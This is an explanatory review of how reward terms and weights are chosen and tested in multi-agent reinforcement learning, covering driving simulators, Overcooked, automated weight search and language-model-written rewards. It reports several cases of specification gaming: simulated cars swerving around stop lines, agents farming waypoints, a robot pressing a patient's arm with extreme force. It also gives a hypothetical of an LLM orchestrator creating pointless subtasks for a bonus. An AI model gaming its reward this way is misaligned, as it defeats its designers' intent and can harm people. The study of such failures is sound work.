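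A designer who randomises the weights must still search for a good distribution of them, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out. Sisask and colleagues had to choose, for example, to vary the collision weight from 0 to 1 and to draw half of the vehicles' lane-centre weights from a range ten times as high as the other half's. Training on so many kinds of driver also takes a lot of simulated driving. Gigaflow's ten-day run covered 1.6 billion kilometres.

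### Loopholes that a heavier penalty leaves open

Sisask and colleagues then tested their networks in another driving simulator, CARLA, with the reward weights set to the top of their training ranges. On one standard set of routes, the Transformer had a driving score of 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. It had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow, but ran far more red lights and stop signs.

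The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations and found that about 84 per cent occurred because the two simulators had different rules. Their own simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counted a violation if the car had crossed the line earlier but had not fully entered the junction when the light turned red.

In the other 16 per cent, the car ran the red light without a penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, which covered only the lane leading into the junction. The weight on red lights was already at its maximum, and raising it further would only strengthen the incentive to take this detour. The error lies in the reward term, which measures whether a car touches a line instead of whether it runs a red light. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction on red, but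 have not yet reported a test of it.

The reward does not fully explain the behaviour either. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow's designers modelled traffic lights and the red-light penalty in much the same way, yet Gigaflow hardly ever ran a red light. Gigaflow's network is about ten times as large, and its designers trained it on different maps, including CARLA's own.

The reward had no term for giving way at a stop or yield line. The researchers set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide unless one of them gave way. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rules. When the researchers hid the stop and yield lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one situation. The cars had developed their own way of sharing a junction, which worked because both had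 the same policy.

It worked less well in CARLA, where a different program controls the other vehicles. The car sometimes moved into the oncoming lane to overtake, and then it and the oncoming vehicle both braked and neither made way. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports a similar weakness in driving agents trained for 100 billion steps. The researchers tested them in traffic made up of agents like themselves and in traffic controlled by a rule-based program called IDM. The gap in performance between the two was larger for agents whose reward included terms for comfort and lane-keeping than for agents with a simpler reward, so the extra terms did not prepare agents better for unfamiliar drivers. The paper credits reward conditioning with narrowing this gap.

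The Tartu cars also showed useful behaviour that had no reward term of its own. In 127 of 128 tests, they changed into the correct lane before turning. They gave way to 85 per cent of pedestrians who were already crossing, usually by passing behind them, but to only 39 per cent of those waiting at the roadside. Leaving out a reward term can therefore be harmless in one case and dangerous in a very similar one.

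### Teams of language models

Language models can also work in teams. One model, the *orchestrator*, divides a task into parts, starts other models (sub-agents) to work on them, and combines their results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how developers train such teams. Some rewards score only the final answer, while *orchestration rewards* also score how the team works, such as how much time it saves by working in parallel and how well the orchestrator splits the task and combines the results.

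The survey covers 84 works up to May 2026, and Zhang assigns a type of reward to 51 of them. Seven fall mainly under orchestration rewards, and 15 combine several types. Zhang selected the works for their relevance, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. Zhang calls the question of how to weight the reward terms "unanswered".

An invented example shows why the weights are difficult to choose. Suppose an orchestrator gets 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of $w$ for each subtask it creates, because its developers want it to learn to delegate:

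| Policy | Chance of a correct answer | Subtasks | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Creates useful subtasks | 80% | 3 | 0.8 + 3w |
| Creates pointless subtasks | 60% | 20 | 0.6 + 20w |

Once $w$ exceeds about 0.012, delegating pointless subtasks earns the most reward. Giving the bonus only for completed subtasks would not help if the pointless ones are easy to complete. Without any bonus, useful delegation is the best policy, but an orchestrator that has never tried it may not discover it. The developers could start with a bonus and gradually reduce it to zero, so that the orchestrator finishes training on correct answers alone. OpenAI Five's designers similarly moved from individual rewards towards the shared reward they ultimately wanted.

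Sharing out the reward is also harder in a large team. Among publicly described systems, Zhang considers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 the clearest example of an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports that K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and that its successor, K2.6, can coordinate up to 300 over 4,000. Zhang treats these as company figures that nobody has independently reproduced. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but neither company has disclosed in its public documentation whether it trained the agents to coordinate.

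If all 100 sub-agents receive the same reward for a correct answer, one that contributed nothing receives as much as one that found the solution. Even with five agents, Dota heroes learned faster at first when they shared less of their reward, and the signal for each of 100 sub-agents is likely to be weaker. A difference reward would address this by rewarding each sub-agent for its own contribution, but only one work in Zhang's survey estimates that contribution for individual messages between agents. The survey also found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

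### What the designers foresaw

The designers of the games and the driving system expected some effects of their rewards and discovered others only in training:

| System | Expected | Discovered in training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Less sharing gives each hero a clearer signal at first | Five heroes crowd into one lane, and one item lowers skill |
| Soccer | Shaping terms help early on but can distort play | The best weight on conceding goals first falls and then rises |
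| Hide-and-seek | Competition leads to new strategies | Hiders run off with boxes, and seekers ride on them |
| Driving in Tartu | Different weights produce different drivers | Cars drive around stop lines and ignore rules on right of way |

Designers predicted fairly well which way a weight would push the quantity it multiplied. A lower collision weight led to more collisions, and a preference for the left of the lane moved cars to the left. Many of the surprises involved something the reward did not measure, such as the unused lanes in Dota, the space outside the play area or the oncoming lane beside a stop line. Changing the existing weights would not have prevented most of these, so the designers had to add a new term, change the environment or accept the behaviour.

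These cases cannot show how often a set of weights fails. Designers usually publish the version that worked, and earlier versions often go unreported. OpenAI Five's 180 days of training were spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions. The published list of major changes omits small adjustments to the reward weights and changes that the designers reversed after training failures. Long runs are also too expensive to repeat many times, so it is often unclear whether the same weights would work again.

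Sisask and colleagues provide a rare comparison, because they closely followed the reward of a successful system, Gigaflow, and reported where their result fell short. Their driving score was 29 against Gigaflow's 93, which means that a designer who copies published weights into a new system still has to test what they do there. The gap does not mean that Gigaflow's weights are bad, since the maps, the networks and the amount of training all differed.

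## Methods for setting the weights

Published weights may not work in a new system, so most designers find their own by trial and error. They choose weights, train the agents, watch the result, change the weights and train again. Nearly all the practitioners in the survey by Booth and colleagues had designed their latest reward function this way, and so had all eight of the driving-research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues. The practice even has a nickname, "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of ways to automate it. (The pun is on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.)

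### Why designers don't try every combination

Testing five weights at five values each gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. Training each combination with five seeds takes 15,625 runs, or about 21 months on one machine if each run takes an hour. Only the ratios between weights affect which policies are optimal, so the designer could fix one weight and need only 3,125 runs, but adding a sixth weight would bring the total back to 15,625. Xie and colleagues mention a robotic dog with 15 objectives, for which five values each would give about 30 billion combinations.

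Changing one weight at a time takes far fewer runs. Starting from one setting of five weights, the designer needs only 20 more settings, or 105 runs in total with five seeds per setting. But the effect of one weight can depend on another.

Suppose the single warehouse robot from the earlier example also pays a penalty for each unit of battery power. The fast policy uses 10 units per shift, the careful policy uses 12 because it takes detours, and the parked policy uses none. As before, a delivery earns 1 point. The optimal policy then depends on the two penalties as follows:

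| Penalty per near-collision | Battery penalty 0.7 | Battery penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fast | Fast |
| 2 | Parked | Careful |

The operator wants the careful policy, and the current penalties are 0.5 and 0.7. Raising only the near-collision penalty makes the robot park, and lowering only the battery penalty changes nothing. Making both changes together would produce the careful policy, but a designer who tries them one at a time, and undoes each when it doesn't help, will return to the original weights and may conclude that the battery penalty is irrelevant. Xie and colleagues found many local peaks when they trained a simulated walker on random weightings, which suggests that real tasks contain similar traps.

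### Two nested loops

Automated methods split the work into two loops. The inner loop trains agents on a weighted reward, as usual. The outer loop measures how good the trained agents are on a separate score and adjusts the weights to improve it. In symbols, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{\mathbf{w}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi_{\mathbf{w}})\big]$$

where $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the policy that a training run with weights $\mathbf{w}$ produces, $F$ is the outer score, and the average is over seeds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces this formulation to Singh, Lewis and Barto, who in 2009 distinguished the reward that an agent learns from and the "fitness" by which a designer judges the agent. They simply tried every candidate reward in a small set.

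The outer score can be much simpler than the reward because it doesn't have to guide learning. A success rate is a poor reward if an untrained agent never succeeds, but it works well for comparing agents after training. The search also scores trained policies rather than optimal ones, so the weights it finds suit the learning algorithm used in the inner loop and may not suit another.

In the simplest version, every evaluation of $F$ requires a complete training run. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid thousands of these runs.

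### Populations of agents

In population-based training, which Liu and colleagues used for their soccer players, the outer loop runs while the agents are still training. Agents with low outer scores copy the networks and reward weights of stronger ones, with small changes to the weights. The search takes about as long as one training run, but it needs enough computers to train the whole population at once. The weights can also change as the agents improve, which suits tasks where the best weights early in training differ from the best ones later.

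This flexibility makes the result harder to reuse. The successful agent has learned from a sequence of weights, and a new agent that trains on the final weights from the start may turn out differently. Frequent comparisons also favour weights that improve results quickly, so the method can discard a setting that would have led to better play later. In a competitive game, an agent's results also depend on the rest of the population. Agents can overtake one another without any of them getting better against outside opponents, so it helps to test them against fixed reference teams as well.

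### Small steps and jumps

MORSE, the method that Xie and colleagues published in 2025, needs two things from the designer: a test of whether an episode succeeded, and a list of reward terms. For a walking robot, the test might be to cover 2 metres within 10 seconds without exceeding a torque limit. MORSE then searches for weights that increase the share of successful episodes:

1. Train the policy for a while on the current weighted reward.
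2. Estimate how a small change in each weight would affect success, and move the weights in the direction that increases it.
3. If progress has stalled, consider jumping to very different weights and restarting the policy.

The estimate in step 2 uses the chain rule:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{d\mathbf{w}}$$

Here $J$ is the expected task success and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network. The first factor describes how success changes with the policy, and the second describes how the trained policy changes with the reward weights. Calculating the second exactly would require inverting a very large matrix, so MORSE approximates it with the first few terms of a series. The estimate is reliable only if the policy has finished adapting to the current weights.

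The jump in step 3 becomes less likely as the policy improves. At a success rate of 90 per cent, the chance of a jump is roughly 10 per cent. MORSE draws a large number of random weightings and tends to pick one that differs from those it has already tried. To measure this difference, it trains a small network to imitate the output of a fixed random network on all the weightings tried so far. A poor imitation on a new weighting indicates that it is unlike the earlier ones.

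Xie and colleagues first tested the outer loop alone, without training any agents. They generated 30 artificial functions that assign a score between 0 and 1 to each pair of weights, and ran ten searches on each function:

| Search method | Functions with a few sharp peaks | Smooth functions | Random neural networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps only | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
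| Jump at fixed intervals | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Jump when stuck, to random weights | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Jump when stuck, to unfamiliar weights (MORSE) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Most of the benefit comes from jumping only when the search is stuck. Jumping on a fixed schedule is worse than never jumping, because it abandons good weights along with bad ones. The preference for unfamiliar weights adds 0.03 on average, which is small compared with the variation between searches.

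The researchers then ran MORSE on eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine reward terms, using eight seeds. It consistently did better than a version that took only small steps, without jumps, and its success rates were comparable to those from weights tuned by human experts. When the researchers also allowed negative weights, the version without jumps got much worse, while MORSE remained stable. For a simulated quadcopter, the weights MORSE found also worked about as well as the experts' weights once the researchers varied the craft's mass and starting position.

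These results depend on reward terms from existing software and on success tests that Xie and colleagues derived from policies trained on the experts' weights. In the three walking and running tasks, for example, they set the limits so that those policies would pass more than 90 per cent of the time. The experiments therefore show that MORSE can recover behaviour that someone has already tuned for. A designer with a new task would have to choose the terms and the limits without that help. Each robot task also had only one agent. In a group, changing one agent's weights changes what the others learn, so the effect of a weight on the trained policies would be harder to estimate.

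### Learning a whole reward for a group

Abboud and Gal designed their method, ARMS, for groups of agents that rarely receive any reward. It uses a neural network to learn a complete reward function instead of tuning weights on hand-written terms, and this function gives the agents a reward after every step.

The method alternates between two activities. For a while, the agents train on the network's current reward. ARMS then takes 8,192 pairs of short trajectory segments from their recent experience and checks which segment in each pair earned more of the original reward. It adjusts the network to agree with these comparisons, using the formula

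$$P(A \text{ is better than } B) = \frac{e^{\hat G(A)}}{e^{\hat G(A)} + e^{\hat G(B)}}$$

where $\hat G$ is the return under the learned reward. If two segments have equal returns, this probability is 50 per cent. If $A$ is ahead by 1 point, it is 73 per cent.

Abboud and Gal prove that replacing the original reward with a learned one leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged if, for every agent and all fixed policies of the others, both rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order. The proof assumes that neither the environment nor the other agents behave randomly. This is a serious restriction, because two rewards can rank a success, a parked car and a crash in the same order but make different risks worth taking. In practice, the network learns from a sample of 16-step segments, so it is not guaranteed to rank all trajectories correctly.

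In the experiments, 8 to 32 agents moved around a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles. Each agent had a planned path to its goal and received a new goal on arrival. The original reward was 0.01 for each waypoint an agent reached along its path, but agents received their rewards only every 20 steps. With one standard learning algorithm and 16 agents, the total original reward by the end of training, averaged over ten seeds, was 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with a distance-based potential and 2,156 with ARMS. When agents received their rewards immediately, ARMS had no advantage.

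ARMS did well on reward, but its 16 agents together reached only about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. They could earn points by moving back and forth onto a waypoint, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle earned reward by circling. The researchers then made the agents explore much more, which raised the figure to about eight goals per episode, or one for every two agents. They counted goals only for agents trained with ARMS, so it is unclear whether the method helped agents reach more of them. On 50 new maps, the ARMS agents had about a third fewer collisions than agents without shaping.

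### Choosing weights after training

A designer can also postpone choosing the weights by using reward conditioning, in which one policy receives its weights as an input. Sisask and colleagues used this method for their simulated cars. After training, anyone can change the weights and see how the behaviour changes within minutes, without another training run.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave this control to the people who worked with the agent. They used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fill a dish and deliver it, and both earn 1 point per delivery. The researchers added separate reward terms for adding an onion, filling a dish and making the delivery, each applied only to the cook who does the action. During training, the weight on each term varied randomly around 0.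 In the study, participants could set each weight to −1, 0 or 1, labelled "Discourage", "Neutral" and "Encourage". A single trained policy therefore covers all 27 combinations.

These settings are stronger than their labels suggest. If a player discourages the agent from adding onions, an agent that adds all three loses 3 points and earns only 1 for the delivery. It does better by leaving the onions to its human partner, even if that slows the team down.

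In one experiment, 59 people played short rounds with this policy and with one trained in ordinary self-play, with the controls hidden and all three weights set to 0. McDonald and Gonzalez report that the policy trained on varied weights was the better partner. They attribute this to the random weights, which expose an agent to partners with many different habits and so prepare it for an unfamiliar human. In another experiment, people found the agent more effective and more enjoyable when they could set its behaviour themselves. These opinions don't establish that the team delivered more soup.

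The designer still has to decide which terms people can adjust and over what range, and the policy may behave badly at weights that weren't used in training. Changing one agent's weights may also achieve little if the other agents' weights stay the same. In the traffic that Sisask and colleagues studied, a cautious driver was still at risk from a reckless one.

### Rewards written by language models

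Language models can write the reward terms as well as the weights. In the usual procedure, the model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one. The model then receives the best reward function, with information about the results, and writes improved versions.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates this with a run of Eureka, one of the best-known methods, in which a robot arm has to press a button. In the first round, the language model wrote eight reward functions, and all of them passed the checks for programming errors. The policy trained with the best one succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts, and the policy trained with the worst never succeeded. Identifying the best function required a training run for each of the eight.

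Researchers could not compare such methods fairly because each group used its own software, language model and tasks. The paper therefore introduces a common benchmark, BIRD, and uses it to test six published methods on robot control. Most searches tried eight reward functions in each of five rounds, so each of these searches trained 40 policies. A method called REvolve, which develops several groups of reward functions in parallel, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

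The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, including some of their own. Only four clearly helped:

- judge a reward function by the version of the policy that earned the most under it, and not automatically by the last version;
- give the language model a summary of the results;
- rank reward functions by how often the task succeeds;
- let the model see the last four turns of the exchange.

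With 30 comparisons, one of these four could be a chance result. Most of the remaining choices had small or uncertain effects, although several came from published methods whose designers had good reasons for them. Intuition seems to be no more reliable for designing the search than for designing the reward. The researchers combined a few simple choices into two methods, which ranked first and second overall, even without the tasks used for development.

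Later rounds improved the policies less than early ones did. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, so the language model mainly adjusts the coefficients and seldom changes the structure. They did not test this explanation directly. In another experiment, they limited the model to 16 reward functions in total. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, it made little difference whether the model wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. Revision helped on three harder tasks.

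The search also doesn't converge on one correct reward function. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's expert-written reward. On the robot-arm tasks, the best reward came significantly closer over five rounds in only 1 of 40 cases and moved further away in 10. Rewards closer to the experts' version did not produce noticeably better policies. This is encouraging for designers because many different sets of terms and weights can apparently train an agent equally well.

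Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, applied the idea to cooperating agents, again in Overcooked. The team earned 20 points per soup and nothing else. A language model wrote four reward functions that added points for intermediate steps, and the researchers trained a pair of agents on each. They ranked the results by the original reward alone. The model also received three diagnostic figures: how evenly the extra points fell to the two agents, whether both tended to receive them at the same time, and how strongly one agent's actions depended on the other's. It then wrote four more reward functions. The average numbers of deliveries per episode were:

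| Kitchen | Original reward only | Best of round 1 | Best of round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The relative gains were largest in the two kitchens where agents without extra points seldom delivered anything. (The 0.15 for Coordination Ring doesn't match the average score of 13 that Urgun and Gungor report for the same agents, which would mean 0.65 deliveries. Either figure is close to zero.)

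It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the language model. The baseline reward gives no intermediate points, so hand-written points for onions and dishes might have helped as much. The final column also shows the best of eight candidates, and picking the best of several runs raises the result even if the candidates are equally good. The reported variation is between test episodes, not training runs, so it doesn't show how large this effect is.

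### Will language models end reward engineering?

Su and colleagues argue that designing rewards by hand for groups of agents is becoming obsolete, and that people should instead state objectives in ordinary language and let language models produce the rewards. They say that a phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" carries meaning that a weighted sum loses, and that a language model can revise the reward as the agents' behaviour changes. They add that managers or safety officers can read and approve a sentence more easily than a list of weights.

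Su and colleagues' main evidence is Eureka, whose rewards did better than those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. They acknowledge that there have been few direct demonstrations with several agents. Urgun and Gungor's study now adds one, although it has no human-designed reward for comparison.

These successes show that language models can do much of a reward designer's work, but they still produce a reward function, usually with weights. They also can't reliably predict which of their proposals will work, as the eight button-pressing rewards show, so someone has to train policies and measure them.

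Ordinary language can leave out the information that weights supply. Su and colleagues point out that the instruction to minimise collisions while maximising throughput applies equally to 2 agents and to 20. However, the instruction doesn't specify how many deliveries are worth one collision, so a language model that turns it into a reward must choose that number. In the three-policy warehouse, a penalty of 0.5 per near-collision leads to fast work, a penalty of 2 to careful work and a penalty of 9 to a parked robot. All three outcomes fit the instruction, so a manager who approved it would not have approved any particular one of them.

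Su and colleagues warn that changing rewards frequently during training may destabilise learning. This happened in one of Keddouri and colleagues' tasks when the weights changed after every episode.

They also cite a method called CARD as evidence that a language model can judge behaviour and improve rewards without human help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes CARD's check differently. A new reward passes if it gives stored successful trajectories higher returns than failed ones, and a person had to supply the definition of success.

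### The outer score has to be right

The same requirement applies to every automated search in this section. An outer loop improves whatever its score measures, so the designer has to get the score right instead of the reward. Suppose the warehouse operator lets a program search for the best near-collision penalty and scores each trained robot by its deliveries. The program will choose a penalty below 2/3, because the fast policy makes the most deliveries, and the robot will have 4 near-collisions per shift. To get the careful policy, the operator has to include near-collisions in the score, either by subtracting points for each one or by setting a limit. Choosing those points or that limit requires the same judgement about deliveries and safety that made the weight difficult to set.

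That judgement is often easier to make in the score. An operator can set a limit of one near-collision per shift on average without worrying whether an untrained robot could learn from it, and can check directly whether the results meet it. Such a limit can still be wrong. In MORSE, a torque limit set too high would let the search settle on weights that wear out the robot. ARMS based its comparisons on points for waypoints, and the agents learned to collect waypoints instead of reaching goals.

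Some methods are designed to work without a numerical score. In RDA, one of the six methods in the BIRD comparison, a model that can interpret images assesses how well the trained agent completed the task, using frames from a video. RDA's results were less consistent on tasks such as assisting a patient, possibly because success depends on things that are hard to see, such as how firmly the robot presses.

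Mistakes in the score do more harm when the search is more powerful. If a program trains 40 policies and keeps the one with the highest score, it also favours policies that benefit from whatever the score leaves out. The BIRD researchers expect this problem to grow as the methods improve. Two of the researchers watched recordings of trained robots and found that some high-scoring ones moved in ways nobody would have wanted.

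## Testing whether the trained behaviour is acceptable

Checks made before training can expose a faulty reward function, but they can't show which policy training will produce. A high return after training is no evidence that the policy's behaviour is acceptable, because training raises the return whatever the reward function measures. In the three-policy warehouse, a robot trained with a penalty of 0.1 per near-collision works fast and earns 9.6 points per shift, while one trained with a penalty of 2 works carefully and earns only 6. The faster robot has four times as many near-collisions.

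*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead. The return was high because the reward left out most of the task.

### Robots that score well and move badly

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares scores with human judgement on a larger scale. Language models wrote the rewards used to train simulated robots. The researchers then scored the robots with a separate measure, which in many tasks was the reward function supplied with the simulator, called the reference reward. Two raters also watched 257 clips of the robots and rated how fully each robot had completed its task and how natural it looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected a robot to do the task.

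On the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75 per cent on the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. To find out whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers hand-wrote simple policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place. These received about as much reward, so the problem is in the reference reward.

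In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it applied more than 3 kilonewtons of force to the simulated patient's arm, which is roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

The only two raters were co-authors of the paper, who knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), although nearly all the naturalness ratings for walking and crawling were at the bottom of the scale. An odd gait may also be acceptable in a robot that only has to cross a room. The force on the patient's arm is a stronger example because measuring it doesn't depend on taste. Most successful robots did not look so strange. Of the 75 clips rated high for completion, 11 were rated low for naturalness.

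### A test procedure

A designer can look for such failures with six kinds of test:

| Test | Reason |
|---|---|
| Measure outcomes that are not in the reward | The return can rise while the outcome gets worse |
| Repeat the training with several seeds | One good run may be luck |
| Train with weights slightly above and below the chosen ones | The chosen weights may lie close to a threshold |
| Change the number of agents | Crowding causes conflicts that a small group rarely meets |
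| Add unfamiliar partners | Agents that learn together can develop habits that only they share |
| Inspect individual episodes | Averages hide rare events, and nobody measures a failure that nobody has thought of |

The test should use measures that are separate from the reward, and these should include the worst moment of an episode as well as the average. A force of 3 kilonewtons during one step adds only 3 newtons to the average over 1,000 steps. If a measure exposes a problem and the designer adds it to the reward, training will optimise it directly, so the next test needs a different measure. The test also needs a different measure from any score the designer used to choose the weights.

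Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, also kept the test conditions separate. A language model developed one reward program on three kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked and another on three simulated battles. Urgun then froze both programs and used them to train new agents in two other kitchens and two other battles, which the language model had not seen. The score counted only deliveries or victories and ignored all the shaping terms. Deliveries were 58 and 53 per cent higher than with the game's default reward, and the average win rate rose from 51 to 90 per cent. (Urgun had looked at one of the new battles in pilot experiments, so the test was not completely blind.)

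Training with several seeds makes a bad equilibrium more likely to show up. If one training run in five ends in a bad equilibrium, three runs will all look fine 51 per cent of the time, but ten runs only 11 per cent. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a cooperative agent with eight seeds each, and in one version three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies. Urgun used one seed to screen drafts of the reward and ten for the final comparison, which saves computing time during screening, where mistakes matter less.

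Testing nearby weights can show whether a small change would alter the behaviour. In the warehouse, a near-collision penalty of 0.7 produces the careful policy, but it is only just above the threshold of 2/3. Although the designer may never intend to use a lower penalty, differences between the real and simulated warehouses can move the threshold past 0.7. Raising and lowering each of five weights gives ten more settings, which require 50 more training runs at five seeds each. Using a policy that takes the reward weights as an input requires much less computation.

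**Different numbers of agents.** Here the designer has to decide whether to test the trained policy or the weights. To test the policy, the designer puts it into a larger or smaller group without further training. The results of such tests vary widely:

- In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), policies trained with four robots succeeded less often as the number of robots grew.
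- *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a loss of less than 1 per cent when the group had at most two agents more or fewer than in training. Larger differences generally brought larger losses.
- In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026), a policy trained with at most 140 agents still did better than the methods it was compared with when 16,000 agents shared a large map.

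Adding agents to the same space also makes it more crowded, so it helps to vary the number of agents and the size of the space separately. To test the weights at a different group size, the designer trains a new group of that size. Urgun's battle reward, developed on teams of five and eight, also worked for a newly trained team of ten, which won 96 per cent of its battles against eleven opponents, compared with 27 per cent under the default reward.

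### Partners trained under other weights

Agents that cooperate well in training may fail with partners from another training run, even if the runs differ only in their random seeds, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out. The penalty game, in which two robots meet in an aisle, shows why. In one run, the first robot might learn to take the north side and the second the south side, while in another they might learn the reverse. Both pairs earn 10. If the first robot from one run meets the second robot from the other, both choose the same side and receive the collision penalty $k$.

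The standard test for this is *cross-play*. For two joint policies $A$ and $B$, each with a first and a second agent, the cross-play score is

$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return of a pair. In the example, each pair scores 10 with its own partner, but the cross-play score is $k$.

Real partners may come from another company, with its own software. Wolski and colleagues tested whether partners trained from other seeds are a fair substitute. They trained 176 policies with 22 variants of a program and kept the 11 variants that played well enough. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from other seeds of the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, so the simpler test with other seeds was adequate here. The result covers only one game and one training method, Other-Play, which is designed to discourage arbitrary habits,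 and all the agents had the same reward.

Partners trained elsewhere may well have learned under different reward weights. For example, two companies' cars could both aim to reach their destinations but weigh speed and safety differently. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) tested this in three Overcooked kitchens. All agents earned the same reward for completing orders. They also received points for six intermediate quantities, such as placing an ingredient in a pot or being close to the soup, each with a weight between 0 and 10. The test partners had trained with randomly chosen weights and a standard algorithm.

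To prepare for such partners, Powell and colleagues chose ten sets of weights. For each set they trained a varied population of agents and one further agent that learned to cooperate with all of them. The ten further agents then voted on every action, and the most common choice won. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the ten sets:

- draw every weight at random;
- divide each weight's range into ten strips and use every strip once, so that the sets cover the range evenly;
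- ask a language model for sets that would perform well and differ from one another;
- train a small network on 41 earlier results and take the sets that it predicts will do best.

Average rewards for completing orders, without the intermediate points, were:

| Agent | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, usual weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten voting agents, usual weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
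| Ten voting agents, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten voting agents, language model's weights | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten voting agents, evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten voting agents, weights predicted to do best | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

The two best methods improved on voting agents with the usual weights by 62 to 119 per cent. Voting alone had already raised the score to 1.6 to 3.3 times that of the single agent, so the varied weights account for only part of the total gain. The even spread did about as well as the prediction network and needed no earlier results.

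The study shows that training under varied weights helps with these partners, but it doesn't show how much harm different weights do. The final results include no partners trained under the usual weights for comparison, and the test partners also differed in their learning algorithm and seeds. A designer who wants to isolate the effect of the weights should test two groups of partners that differ only in their reward weights.

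Simple hand-written partners are also useful because they make the cause of a failure easier to find. *PopGen* (2026) uses four in each of its environments. In Overcooked, one only fetches onions and loads the pot, and another waits at the pot until the soup is ready, then serves it. An agent that has learned to divide the work in only one way will do badly with at least one of them.

### Who gains and who gets hurt

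For a group, the designer also has to measure how reward and harm are distributed among the agents, because an average doesn't show whether one agent is exploiting another. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma, a weight of 0.3 on the other agent's payoff raised the total but left one agent with 5 and the other with 0.

Two common ways of reporting results would hide this exploitation. One is to list each agent's training reward, which includes the weighted share of the other agent's payoff. The exploited agent's training reward is 1.5 although its own payoff is zero, so its loss doesn't show. The designer therefore has to record the original payoffs.

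Averaging each agent's payoff over several seeds can also hide exploitation. If the first agent is the exploiter in half the runs and the second in the other half, both average 2.5 and the outcome looks fair. The designer can avoid this by calculating the gap between the agents' payoffs and the lowest individual payoff in each run before averaging.

Harm should also be measured separately for each group, including people who aren't agents in the system, such as pedestrians. In the simulated traffic in Tartu, a single collision rate would have hidden the extra risk that reckless vehicles created for cautious ones. Unequal rewards matter when the agents act for different people, or when the same people always bear the risk. They need not matter among warehouse robots, since a robot doesn't suffer if another makes all the deliveries.

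### Watching individual episodes

Some failures can be found only by examining what the agents do. In one of Urgun's kitchens, agents trained on the default reward left the second of two pots empty in all eight recorded episodes. The number of deliveries alone could not have shown why they were slow. The language model found the unused pot by analysing the recordings, then wrote a new reward that took it into account and made several other changes. Agents trained on the new reward used both pots, and deliveries rose from nine to twelve per episode.

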